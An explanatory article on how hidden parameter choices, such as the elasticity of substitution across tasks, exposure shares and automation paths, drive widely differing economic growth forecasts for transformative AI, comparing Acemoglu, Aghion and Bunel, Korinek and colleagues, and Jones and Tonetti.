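# Hidden parameter choices in economic growth models of transformative AI

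## What the models do and where their assumptions hide

An economic growth model is a set of equations describing how a country's output changes as its workforce, machines and technology change. Economists built these models to explain the steady rise of incomes in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution. In recent years they have used them to ask what would happen to output and wages if artificial intelligence took over much of the work people do.

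Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Even within a single model, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) get output in 2030 that is 1.6 to 32 percent above its path without AI, depending on their input values.

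Disagreement about the technology explains only part of this gap. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, assume that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they still call growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 or 5 percent is a better guess. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, run a simulation in which automated AI research leads within six years to a singularity, when the model's output becomes infinite. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) attributes the range of views in this field to assumptions about which tasks AI covers, how much those tasks depend on one another, how quickly firms adopt AI and whether AI speeds up innovation.

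Few of these assumptions reach the public. A forecast is reported as one number, such as GDP 32 percent higher in 2030, without the decisions behind it. A hidden choice is a parameter value, formula, omission, time path or definition that determines a model's conclusion but does not appear in its headline result. The paper may still disclose it. Korinek and colleagues list many of theirs in plain words in their introduction, but a reader who sees only the 32 percent figure will miss them.

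### Output, capital and labour

At the core of a growth model is a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. In its barest form it reads

Y = F(K, L)

where Y is the economy's output in a year (its GDP), K is capital, meaning machines, buildings and software, and L is labour, the work that people do. Economists usually assume that doubling both inputs doubles output. In competitive markets each input earns what its last unit adds, so the formula also settles who gets the income. In the United States roughly 60 percent goes to labour and 40 percent to capital.

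Output grows faster than growth in labour and capital can account for. Economists call the remainder total factor productivity growth, or TFP growth. In Korinek and colleagues' model, GDP in the economy without AI grows by 2 percent a year. The labour force grows by a third of a percent, which at a 60 percent share contributes 0.2 points. Capital grows by 2 percent, which at a 40 percent share contributes 0.8 points. TFP growth accounts for the remaining point.

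Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, as Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Electricity, engines and computers all arrived in that time, and none shifted the trend for long.

Capital alone cannot have kept that trend going. Suppose a country doubles its machines while its workforce and technology stay the same. Under the most common formula, Cobb–Douglas, a capital share of 40 percent means output rises by about 32 percent (2 to the power 0.4). A second doubling raises output by another 32 percent, to 1.74 times the original, but wear and tear has quadrupled. Eventually everything the country saves goes into replacing old machines, and growth stops. Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that once workers are running all the machines they can manage, one more machine adds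 very little.

Technology that makes each hour of work more productive can keep incomes rising. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put its pace in the developed world at about 2 percent a year. They explain that inventors favour this kind of technology because capital accumulates along with output while labour does not. Labour is then the scarcer input and holds output back, so making it more productive is the most profitable choice. It is harder to explain why the pace has stayed so steady. Davidson's account is that the number of researchers has grown exponentially while each further gain in technology has taken more research than the last, and the two trends have roughly cancelled out.

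### Tasks, and machines that pay for machines

A formula with one lump of capital and one lump of labour has no natural place for AI, which takes over some activities and leaves others alone. Task-based models supply one. Output in them comes from many tasks, each of which people or machines perform, and automation moves a task from people to machines. Joseph Zeira published an early and very simple version in 1998. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter from 2019, reduce it to one line:

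Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here A is the general level of technology, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of tasks that machines perform. If A grows at a rate g, output per person grows in the long run at g/(1−α). Dividing by 1−α accounts for a feedback loop in which better technology raises output, people invest part of the extra output in new machines, and those machines raise output again. The more tasks machines perform, the more of each round's gain carries over into the next. If g is 1 percent a year, output per person grows by 1.67 percent a year when machines perform 40 percent of tasks, 5 percent when they perform 80 percent, and 20 percent when they perform 95 percent.

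A firm can spend part of its output on another machine, but a rich country cannot turn its income into more workers in the same way. As long as some tasks need a person, the number of people limits what all the machines can achieve. Once machines can do every task, that limit disappears, and everything used in production grows along with output.

The speed of growth then depends on how much a machine produces and what share of that output people reinvest. Suppose a country saves a quarter of its output and loses 5 percent of its machines to wear each year. If each robot produces its own cost in a year, the number of robots will grow by 20 percent a year. If each robot produces only 11.5 percent of its cost, the return that Korinek and colleagues assign to capital today, the reinvested output will not even replace the robots that wear out. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that output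 grows rapidly unless people save almost nothing or machines copy themselves very slowly. If research also improves the robots each year, the growth rate itself rises.

Aghion and colleagues point out a weakness in Zeira's formula. It implies that growth and capital's share of income should both have kept rising as machines took over tasks during the past two centuries, but for most of the twentieth century neither did. To fix this, they add a parameter, the elasticity of substitution across tasks (σ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, a task that machines cannot do becomes a weak link that limits output, because no amount of the other tasks can replace it.

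In an economy with machines on half the tasks, equal amounts of capital and labour, and a σ of 0.5, an unlimited supply of machines would at most double output. At a σ of 1, adding machines would raise output without limit. Aghion and colleagues also show that the weak-link economy can grow at a steady rate if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Labour still earns about two-thirds of income when people do hardly any of the tasks, because those tasks have become so expensive compared with everything machines make.

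### The models since 2019

In 2021, William Nordhaus asked, without modelling individual tasks, what would happen if AI changed a single parameter, the ease with which capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. Trammell and Korinek explain that above a certain value of this parameter, capital accumulation keeps output growing exponentially without new technology or more people. Nordhaus also looked for signs of such a shift in economic statistics and found none. Growth was not speeding up, information technology was not coming to dominate the capital stock, and capital's share of income had risen only modestly, for reasons that had little to do with computers. Trammell and Korinek report the same result with data up to 2025. They do not find this reassuring, because an acceleration that starts in automated research would come abruptly, with little trace in the statistics beforehand.

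Davidson's report, published the same year for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), covered 10,000 years of growth. World output first grew faster than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3 percent around 1400 and faster than 3 percent soon after 1900. Davidson explained this acceleration with a feedback loop in which ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. More output can also pay for more AI systems, so AI that does research would restore the loop. Davidson concluded that growth above 30 percent a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was also plausible.

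Trammell and Korinek's review came out in 2023, and a thoroughly rewritten version appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. It puts the models into one notation and changes their assumptions in turn. Automating production alone greatly speeds up growth under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research alone may or may not, depending mainly on the ideas production function, the equation that turns research effort and existing knowledge into new technology. The results for wages are the least settled. If machines replace people perfectly, wages stagnate, and if production also uses a natural resource in fixed supply, wages fall towards zero. The resource slows growth much less than one might expect. When it receives 5 percent of income, full automation still raises the long-run growth rate more than tenfold. Trammell and Korinek attach no probabilities to these cases.

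Much of the work since 2025 adds detail about AI itself. Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) built *GATE*, an integrated assessment model that combines a model of the economy with one of AI development so that users can compare policies. They put it online so that anyone can try other parameters. That September, the organisers of a Stanford conference told the economists speaking there to start by assuming that transformative AI exists, according to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. The conference papers therefore examine its consequences and mostly leave aside whether it will arrive. Pascual Restrepo found that human wages may settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. Benjamin Jones argued that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold innovation back however capable AI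 becomes.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the timing of each task's automation depend on costs, whereas Aghion and colleagues assumed a schedule. They fit their model to US data going back to 1950. In their model, growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but so gradually that output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and 19 percent higher by 2060 than it would otherwise have been. These figures come from a January draft that Jones and Tonetti call very preliminary.

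The economist Anton Korinek co-wrote two 2026 papers, the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years and the scenario model that cannot produce one. His opinion of AI can hardly have changed that much within a year, so the difference has to lie in how the two teams built their models.

### Five places where a choice can hide

The simplest kind of hidden assumption is a parameter that keeps the same value in every run. Korinek and colleagues vary the pace of AI across three scenarios but hold σ at 0.5 in all of them, although they note that estimates fall on both sides of 1. Their range from 1.6 to 32 percent therefore does not reflect uncertainty about σ.

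An assumption built into the functional form, the shape of the equation itself, is harder to spot. Zeira's formula sets σ to 1, but σ doesn't appear in it, so a reader can easily miss the assumption.

A model's assumptions can also lie in the channels it leaves out. Korinek and colleagues do not allow for rapid advances in robots, so AI in their model can reach the work of managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, who make up 62.4 percent of employment, but not that of builders or electricians. They acknowledge this limit and give it as the main reason they stop at 2030. They also leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so no singularity can occur in their model. They describe their estimate of AI's effect on innovation as probably a lower bound.

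A time path that the modeller sets by hand can matter more than any of these. In the same paper, the share of tasks that AI affects rises along an S-shaped curve from 14 percent in mid-2026 to 20, 30 or 50 percent in 2030. The starting point is based on measurements of AI use, but the authors chose the end points, staying within the range of tasks that earlier research rated as feasible for AI. Most of the difference between their scenarios comes from that choice and similar ones about adoption and productivity gains. Aghion and colleagues acknowledged the same difficulty in 2019. They took the path of automation as given because economists did not know how to specify the details that determine whether automation outpaces the falling price of what machines make.

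The definition of "explosive growth" can also hide a choice. Davidson (2021) defined it as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses nearly the same test, but requires a year's output to exceed 130 percent of the highest earlier level, so that a rebound after a disaster doesn't count. Davidson and colleagues (2026) instead use the term for growth whose rate keeps rising, whatever its level. Steady growth of 35 percent a year would therefore be explosive only under the older definition, while growth that crept up from 2 percent to 2.1 and kept rising would be explosive only under the newer one.

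The second case is close to what Jones and Tonetti find. In one of their three simulated futures, growth is hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate keeps rising until output becomes infinite at a finite date. In another, people always do a few of the tasks, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people themselves improve. Output per person is almost the same in these two futures for the next 75 years.

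## One productivity formula and three very different forecasts

Some of the best-known forecasts for the next decade multiply four numbers instead of simulating growth, so a reader can see which number causes a disagreement. Acemoglu (2024) set out the method in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* and estimated a very small effect. Other economists have since used the same or a similar formula and got totals ranging from about the same size to about twenty times as large.

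### From savings on tasks to productivity

The method rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose one task accounts for 2 percent of GDP and a new tool makes it 10 percent cheaper. By Hulten's theorem, TFP then rises by 2 percent of 10 percent, or 0.2 percent. For the whole economy, one adds up these products:

TFP gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (the task's share of GDP × the cost saving on it)

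The theorem holds for small changes in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output. In such an economy, the last hour of work adds the same value in every task, so moving a few hours from the task AI made cheaper to other tasks adds almost nothing. The calculation can therefore leave out how prices and jobs shift in response. It also doesn't matter whether AI replaces a worker or helps one, as long as the cost falls by the same amount.

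Acemoglu applies the theorem to AI by splitting each of its two quantities in half:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

An exposed task is one where AI could do more than half of the work. The last factor is included because AI saves only the wage part of a task's cost. Acemoglu's inputs give 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or about 0.66 percent over ten years. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, which gives about 6.8 percent. The MIT Stone Center's online tool, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows the two calculations side by side and lets readers change the inputs.

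| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Replacing Acemoglu's inputs with Aghion and Bunel's one at a time, from the top down, raises the result from 0.66 percent to 2.0, 4.3, 6.4 and finally 6.8 percent. On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap, the share worth automating for a third and the cost saving for a sixth. The labour share hardly matters, and the two sides do not really disagree about it, since Aghion and Bunel write that they keep Acemoglu's value. They give that value as 0.57, but it is 0.535 in his published paper.

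### The evidence behind each input

Both exposure figures come from ratings of what AI could do, not records of its use. Acemoglu's 20 percent traces back to a study by Eloundou and colleagues. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate 19,265 work tasks by how much of each AI could perform with the help of software that did not yet exist, and compared its ratings with human ones. The study does not estimate when AI would perform these tasks or what the cost savings would be.

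Arnon (2025) used the same ratings and got 40 percent in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The results differ because the two economists read one label differently. Eloundou and colleagues had a category for tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 percent, and for convenience they gave it a score of 0.5. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do half of each task, and he excluded the whole category because he dropped every task at half or below. Arnon kept it, and also gave more weight to tasks that AI could do almost entirely. Putting 40 percent into Acemoglu's formula doubles his result to 1.3 percent without any new evidence about AI.

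Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks in them. The 60 percent is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar. Another study that rated tasks, by Gmyrek and colleagues, found 18.5 percent in advanced countries. Choosing between abilities and tasks can therefore triple the forecast, and no one has yet tested either approach against what firms end up automating.

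The share of tasks worth automating has the weakest support. Acemoglu and his critics Aghion and Bunel both start from Svanberg and colleagues, who compared the cost of AI with the cost of workers for visual tasks, such as inspecting products, and found AI cost-effective in 23 percent of them. Acemoglu extends this figure to all exposed tasks, including writing and programming, which he admits is "not an innocuous step". He also applies it to the next ten years. Aghion and Bunel object that this amounts to assuming AI will not get cheaper, since the figure reflects costs at the time of the study. If costs fall by 22 percent a year, as an estimate of computing prices suggests, the share rises to about 50 percent in ten years. If they halve every year, it reaches about 80 percent. Acemoglu replies that computing is only part of the cost, since firms also pay for programming and data. Even so,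 constant costs over ten years are harder to defend than falling costs.

The cost savings come from only three experiments, all published in 2023. Programmers with an AI assistant wrote a small web server 55.8 percent faster, office workers with ChatGPT finished short writing jobs 40 percent faster, and customer service staff resolved 14 percent more queries. Acemoglu leaves out the programmers because their task was narrow and well suited to the tool, and averages the other two results to get 27 percent. Aghion and Bunel include all three but replace the 14 percent with 25 percent, the gain customer service staff reached after a few months, which gives an average of 40 percent. Arnon's average over seven studies is about 25 percent, which he expects to rise to 40 percent over the coming decades. The AI systems in the three experiments are now several generations old.

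Aghion and Bunel also give a plausible range for every input except the labour share. Combining the low ends gives 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, and combining the high ends gives 1.24. They call their headline estimate of 0.68 points a median, but it uses an exposure value near the top of its range and a cost saving at the very top. Using the midpoints of the three ranges would give 4.3 percent over ten years instead of 6.8.

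### Why Acemoglu expects little and others expect more

Acemoglu considers even 0.66 percent too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn because success is plain to see and follows from a few simple steps, such as boiling an egg or writing a routine piece of code. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is harder because it depends on many circumstances and there is no large record of correct answers to learn from. An AI system therefore has to copy what doctors do and will tend to perform like an average doctor. Acemoglu classifies about 73 percent of exposed work as easy. For the rest he assumes a saving of 7 percent, half of what the customer service staff achieved, and acknowledges that this is a guess. The assumption lowers the total to 0.53 percent.

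He also expects firms to adopt AI slowly. Fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a major technology, which by one estimate took at least 20 years with digital technology. The 2019 figure is out of date. Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, although use is a looser test than investment. From this and other data, they estimate that AI did about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026. Acemoglu's product implies that this share will reach 4.6 percent by about 2034.

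Aghion and Bunel draw the opposite lesson from the history of slow adoption. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity because factories first had to replace the central shaft that drove all their machines. But they date the start of AI to the 1990s, when machine learning took over from hand-written rules, so by their count the thirty years are nearly over. As a check on the formula, they also consider what would happen if AI matched earlier technologies. A repeat of Europe's electricity boom in the 1920s would add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and a repeat of the American computer boom around 2000 would add 0.8. Both figures are for output per worker, which also rises when firms buy more machines, so they should be somewhat higher than a TFP forecast.

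### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published their paper in September 2026 through the research institute of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They ran three sets of inputs through one model instead of choosing between low and high inputs. Each set assumes paths from mid-2026 to the start of 2030 for how many tasks AI affects, how often people use it for them, how much it saves each time, how much of the work it does alone and how many new tasks appear for people. The model then calculates output, wages and unemployment.

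| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost where people use AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
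| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. It also includes a survey of 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, and the typical answers, put through the model, imply GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI. It reports that some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

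Acemoglu's 0.66 percent and Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent are gains in TFP, so they are comparable with Korinek and colleagues' TFP gains of 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent, not with the headline GDP figures. Korinek and colleagues also count six years from 2024, while the other two forecasts count ten. The modest scenario has almost the same total gain as Acemoglu's forecast, but its yearly gain is nearly twice as large, at 0.12 points against 0.07 in the MIT Stone Center's conversion. The same conversion gives an average of 2.1 points a year for the extreme scenario, but growth rises steeply over the period. In the last year, TFP grows by 7.3 percent, compared with 1 percent without AI.

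The inputs also measure different things. Acemoglu's 23 percent is the share of tasks in which AI would be profitable, while Korinek and colleagues' corresponding figure is the share of work that people actually do with AI. Korinek and colleagues express savings as logarithms (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80), which the table above converts into percentages. The same 0.30 can be stated as a 26 percent fall in costs, almost exactly Acemoglu's figure, or as a 35 percent rise in productivity, which looks much larger. Their savings for mid-2026 come from newer trials and from firms at the frontier. An estimate based on people's conversations with Claude puts the gain at nearly fivefold, far above even the extreme scenario.

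### What the formula leaves out

The four-factor product has no term for new capital. When productivity rises, firms invest more, and when they automate a task they must buy machines or computing power. Acemoglu adds this investment afterwards. In the simplest case he assumes that capital grows in step with output, and a TFP gain of 0.66 percent becomes a GDP gain of 1.16 percent. A fuller calculation gives up to 1.56 percent. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios the GDP gain is more than twice the TFP gain, and how much more depends on how readily investors supply capital. Acemoglu warns against treating all the extra GDP as a benefit, because people have to consume less to pay for the investment.

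Acemoglu also leaves out new tasks because AI developers do not seem to be aiming for them, though he writes that they could raise output by more than all the savings on existing tasks. He expects some new tasks to do harm, such as producing deepfakes and manipulative advertising. He estimates the effect from an experiment in which students wanted $53 a month on average to give up TikTok or Instagram, but would have paid $19 a month to have everyone in their social circle leave. In a calculation he calls very speculative, harmful new tasks could add 2 percent to GDP while lowering welfare by 0.72 percent. In Korinek and colleagues' model, new tasks return some income to workers but add nothing to productivity directly.

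In Jones and Tonetti's account, a firm gains little when it first switches a task to a machine, because it switches when the machine and a worker cost about the same. The gain comes later, as machines improve much faster than people do. A formula with one fixed saving per task leaves out this gain, but Korinek and colleagues let the saving grow in two of their three scenarios.

The formula also leaves out faster innovation. Acemoglu thinks large effects on science are unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel think their estimate may be too low for this reason. They also think it may be too high, because a few large companies control the data and computing power AI needs and could keep out competitors. Korinek and colleagues include research, but it adds well under 1 percent to productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. More than one of their reviewers thought this was too little.

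### Why the formula weakens when gains are large

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, because it weights each task by its initial share of GDP. If the elasticity of substitution across tasks (σ) is 0.5, as Korinek and colleagues assume, people buy more of a task when AI makes it cheaper, but their total spending on it falls. The task's share of GDP shrinks, so each further saving on it adds less to productivity.

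Multiplying the four inputs is a shortcut for the model's exact equation, and its error is negligible for Acemoglu's small numbers. In the substantial scenario, the shortcut gives 0.032 and the exact equation gives 0.029. With the extreme inputs, the figures are 0.144 and about 0.122, so the shortcut overstates the gain by nearly a fifth. That error is small next to the tenfold gap that comes from the inputs. The shortcut would instead understate the gain if σ were above 1, because people would then spend a growing share of their income on the tasks that AI makes cheaper.

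## How far one task can replace another

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI use raises total factor productivity by about 13 percent by 2030 when the elasticity of substitution across tasks (σ) is 0.5. The same equation gives 12 percent when σ is 0.3 and 15 percent when it is 0.9. The choice of σ matters little here because AI cuts the cost of its tasks by only 55 percent. But if machines did half of all tasks for free, output could rise by about a third with a σ of 0.3 and without limit with a σ of 1.

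### Where the ceiling comes from

Most task-based models combine tasks into output with a constant-elasticity production function. With two kinds of task it reads

Y = [a · H^((σ−1)/σ) + b · M^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where H is the output of the tasks people do, M is the output of the tasks machines do, and a and b are fixed weights. Suppose the machines' tasks become 1 percent cheaper compared with the people's. Buyers then use more of them, and the ratio of M to H rises by σ percent. At a σ of 2, the quantity grows faster than the price falls, so these tasks take a growing share of spending. At a σ of 1, the two changes cancel out, the shares never move, and the formula turns into Cobb–Douglas. Below 1, the share shrinks. The function gets its name from the assumption that σ is the same at every price.

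Now let the machines' tasks become free, so that M grows without limit. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. The M term therefore shrinks to zero, which leaves

Y = a^(σ/(σ−1)) · H

Nobody can observe the weight a. In a competitive market, though, it is tied to the share of spending that went to people's tasks before the change, which is s = a · (H/Y)^((σ−1)/σ). Using this to eliminate a, Jones and Tonetti arrive at the ceiling:

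new output ÷ old output = s^(−σ/(1−σ))

This result assumes that everyone stays in their original task. Workers whose tasks machines have taken over could instead move into the remaining ones. If people originally did every task, each remaining task would then get 1/s times as many workers. H would rise by the same factor, and the ceiling would become s^(−1/(1−σ)).

The table gives both ceilings, as multiples of the original output, for an economy in which people keep half of the tasks.

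| σ | Workers stay put | Workers move into the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Raising the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the ceiling on output as much as thirty-two-fold. Whether workers can move to the remaining tasks matters more as fewer remain. If people keep only 5 percent of the tasks and σ is 0.3, the ceiling is 3.6 times the original output when workers stay in their original tasks and 72 times when they all move to that 5 percent.

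Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to today's economy, keeping workers where they are. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so producing all of it for free would raise GDP by about 2 percent at a σ of 0.5. Doing all cognitive work for free, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than 20 percent at a σ of 0.3 and by 50 percent at 0.5. At 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

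These gains are larger if the displaced workers find other jobs. If they all move into manual work, doubling the workforce there, and the stock of machines in the rest of the economy stays the same, the gain from free cognitive work rises to 48 percent at a σ of 0.3 and to 100 percent at 0.5. Readers who see only the figure of less than 20 percent can't tell that it assumes half of the country's workers have nothing useful to do.

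### Which value modellers choose, and why

Korinek and colleagues take their σ of 0.5 from Acemoglu and Restrepo, who took it from Humlum's estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They also use 0.5 within each task, so in their model a lawyer's contract review and an AI's are as hard to substitute for each other as contract review and plumbing are.

Epoch AI's *GATE* model sets σ to about 0.61 by default, and its documentation advises extra care with this setting. Davidson and colleagues set σ to 1 in the baseline of their singularity simulation, which removes the ceiling. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and Charles Jones is also an author of the paper that uses 0.5.

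Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on studies of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. A meta-analysis of many such studies finds an average elasticity of 0.3, and two recent studies estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ because capital replaces labour more easily than one task replaces another. When wages rise, firms use more machines in the tasks machines already do, and also give machines tasks that workers used to do.

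They also point to computers. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. If σ were above 1, that share should have grown as computers became cheaper.

Other evidence points the other way. A footnote in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) contrasts a 2014 study by Karabarbounis and Neiman, which estimated the elasticity between capital and labour to be above 1, with a later study that estimated it to be below 1. It attributes the gap largely to differences in method. An upper limit above 1 would not rule out a σ of 1. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), a draft of the article published in 2021, Nordhaus reviewed earlier studies and could not reliably distinguish the elasticity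 from 1. He also found that information capital, which includes software and computers, replaced other inputs fairly easily, with an elasticity above 1. For the equipment alone, the elasticity may have dropped below 1 since 2000.

Better data would settle only part of this. Economists measure σ from modest changes in prices and wages, but the ceiling depends on what happens when a price falls to almost nothing. Suppose half of all spending goes to tasks that become 20 percent cheaper. Their share of spending falls from 50 to 48.9 percent if σ is 0.8 and to 49.4 percent if it is 0.9. That difference of half a percentage point is very hard to detect in real data, where tastes, trade and taxes change at the same time, but the ceiling is 16 if σ is 0.8 and 512 if it is 0.9.

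The formula also assumes that σ stays the same however far prices fall, and Nordhaus sees no reason why the elasticity between capital and labour should be constant even over time. Once everything else is nearly free, σ could rise if people find ways around an expensive human task, or fall if they run out of ways to do so. No historical data cover an economy in which half of the tasks cost nothing.

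Estimates for broad groups may not carry over to individual tasks either. Managers, office staff and manual workers can replace each other to some extent because customers can switch between the products they make, but the steps of a single operation, such as anaesthesia and surgery, can hardly replace each other. *AI and jobs* adds that how easily machines replace people also depends on how managers divide up the work, so the same technology can replace workers in one company and support them in another.

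A σ above 1 could hold automation back. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve with the data they gather. In its model, when σ is below 1, capital flows to the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. When σ is above 1, capital flows to the tasks that machines already do well, which then yield even more data. Automation could in principle get stuck on those few tasks, depending on how quickly additional data lose their value.

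### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti ask how much past growth came from automation and use the answer to calibrate a model of the future. Their main data cover American private business from 1950 to 2023. They also study agriculture over a similar period and the computer, car, software and retail industries from 1987 to 2017.

In this framework, machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task. Output depends on how fast machines improve, how fast people improve and how many tasks have switched from people to machines.

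Official statistics do not record how many tasks have switched from people to machines, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate the number. For each sector, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how much of each task was done by machines, at roughly ten-year intervals. By this estimate, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, and took over an average of 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call this a heroic measurement.

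When machines take over tasks, the same number of workers get more of each remaining task done. At a σ of 0.3, automating 1 percent of the remaining human tasks makes labour as a whole about 1.4 percent more productive. Automating 1.7 percent of those tasks a year therefore accounts for all of the 2.3 percent annual growth in this measure. People's own improvement on individual tasks and every other source of TFP growth add up to −0.1 percent a year.

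Nearly all TFP growth, which averaged 1.2 percent a year, must then have come from better machines. Capital earned 35 percent of income, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce that growth. Jones and Tonetti treat this figure as a minimum. They assume that firms tend to automate the tasks that take people the most work, because things people find hard, such as chess or long calculations, are often easy for machines. Automating such tasks would have freed even more labour than the calculation allows for.

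In one calculation of automation's contribution, no task switches to machines after 1950, but machines still improve as quickly as they actually did. In this case, at least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 disappears, because the tasks still done by people hold output back.

Both results are sensitive to the inputs. If ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation is twice the true pace, the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. If σ is 0.5, the gap rises to 6.2 points, and stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated 134 percent of TFP growth, leaving productivity lower than at the start. The remaining sources of growth would then have shrunk by 0.9 percent a year, which would be odd in a period of better health and rising living standards. Either σ is well below 0.5 or ChatGPT's estimate is too high. The gap also changed substantially between Jones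 and Tonetti's drafts, from 5 points or more in February 2026 to at least 3 points across all sectors in March.

In the simulations of the future, the economy also spends a fixed share of output on research. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, and better machines take over more tasks, including those in research. The simulations use two rates of machine improvement relative to people, 3.6 percentage points a year (the rate in private business) and 9.5 (the rate in the computer industry). Each rate is used to simulate one future in which people always keep 3 percent of the tasks, one in which machines eventually take over everything, and one in which the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

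At the speed of private business, growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In the scenario where the human share never quite reaches zero, growth rises toward 19 percent a year, but so slowly that no one alive today would see it reach that rate.

At the computer industry's speed, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. Jones and Tonetti regard the two speeds as extremes and expect reality to lie between them.

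A low σ therefore delays an explosion in this model, but only tasks that machines can never do prevent it. Jones and Tonetti suggest candidates such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a house and running a kindergarten class. Whether machines will ever do these depends on what robots become able to do and on what people want from other people, and cannot be determined from data on past automation.

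Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones present the work, objected to its timing in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). In the version discussed there, growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects machines to take over tasks earlier than Jones allows for, and so expects growth of at least 30 percent by then.

### Baumol's cost disease and its critics

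The economist William Baumol described the mechanism behind weak links in the 1960s, using the performing arts as an example. When productivity rises in some industries and stays flat in others, the products of the lagging industries become relatively more expensive. If people do not cut back much on these products, the lagging industries take up a growing share of spending, and growth in the whole economy slows towards the pace of those industries.

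Suppose σ is 0.5 and half of all spending initially goes to tasks that machines take over. If the price of those tasks falls by 90 percent, they make up 24 percent of spending. If it falls by 99 percent in total, they make up 9 percent, and a further price cut of 10 percent raises productivity by less than 1 percent.

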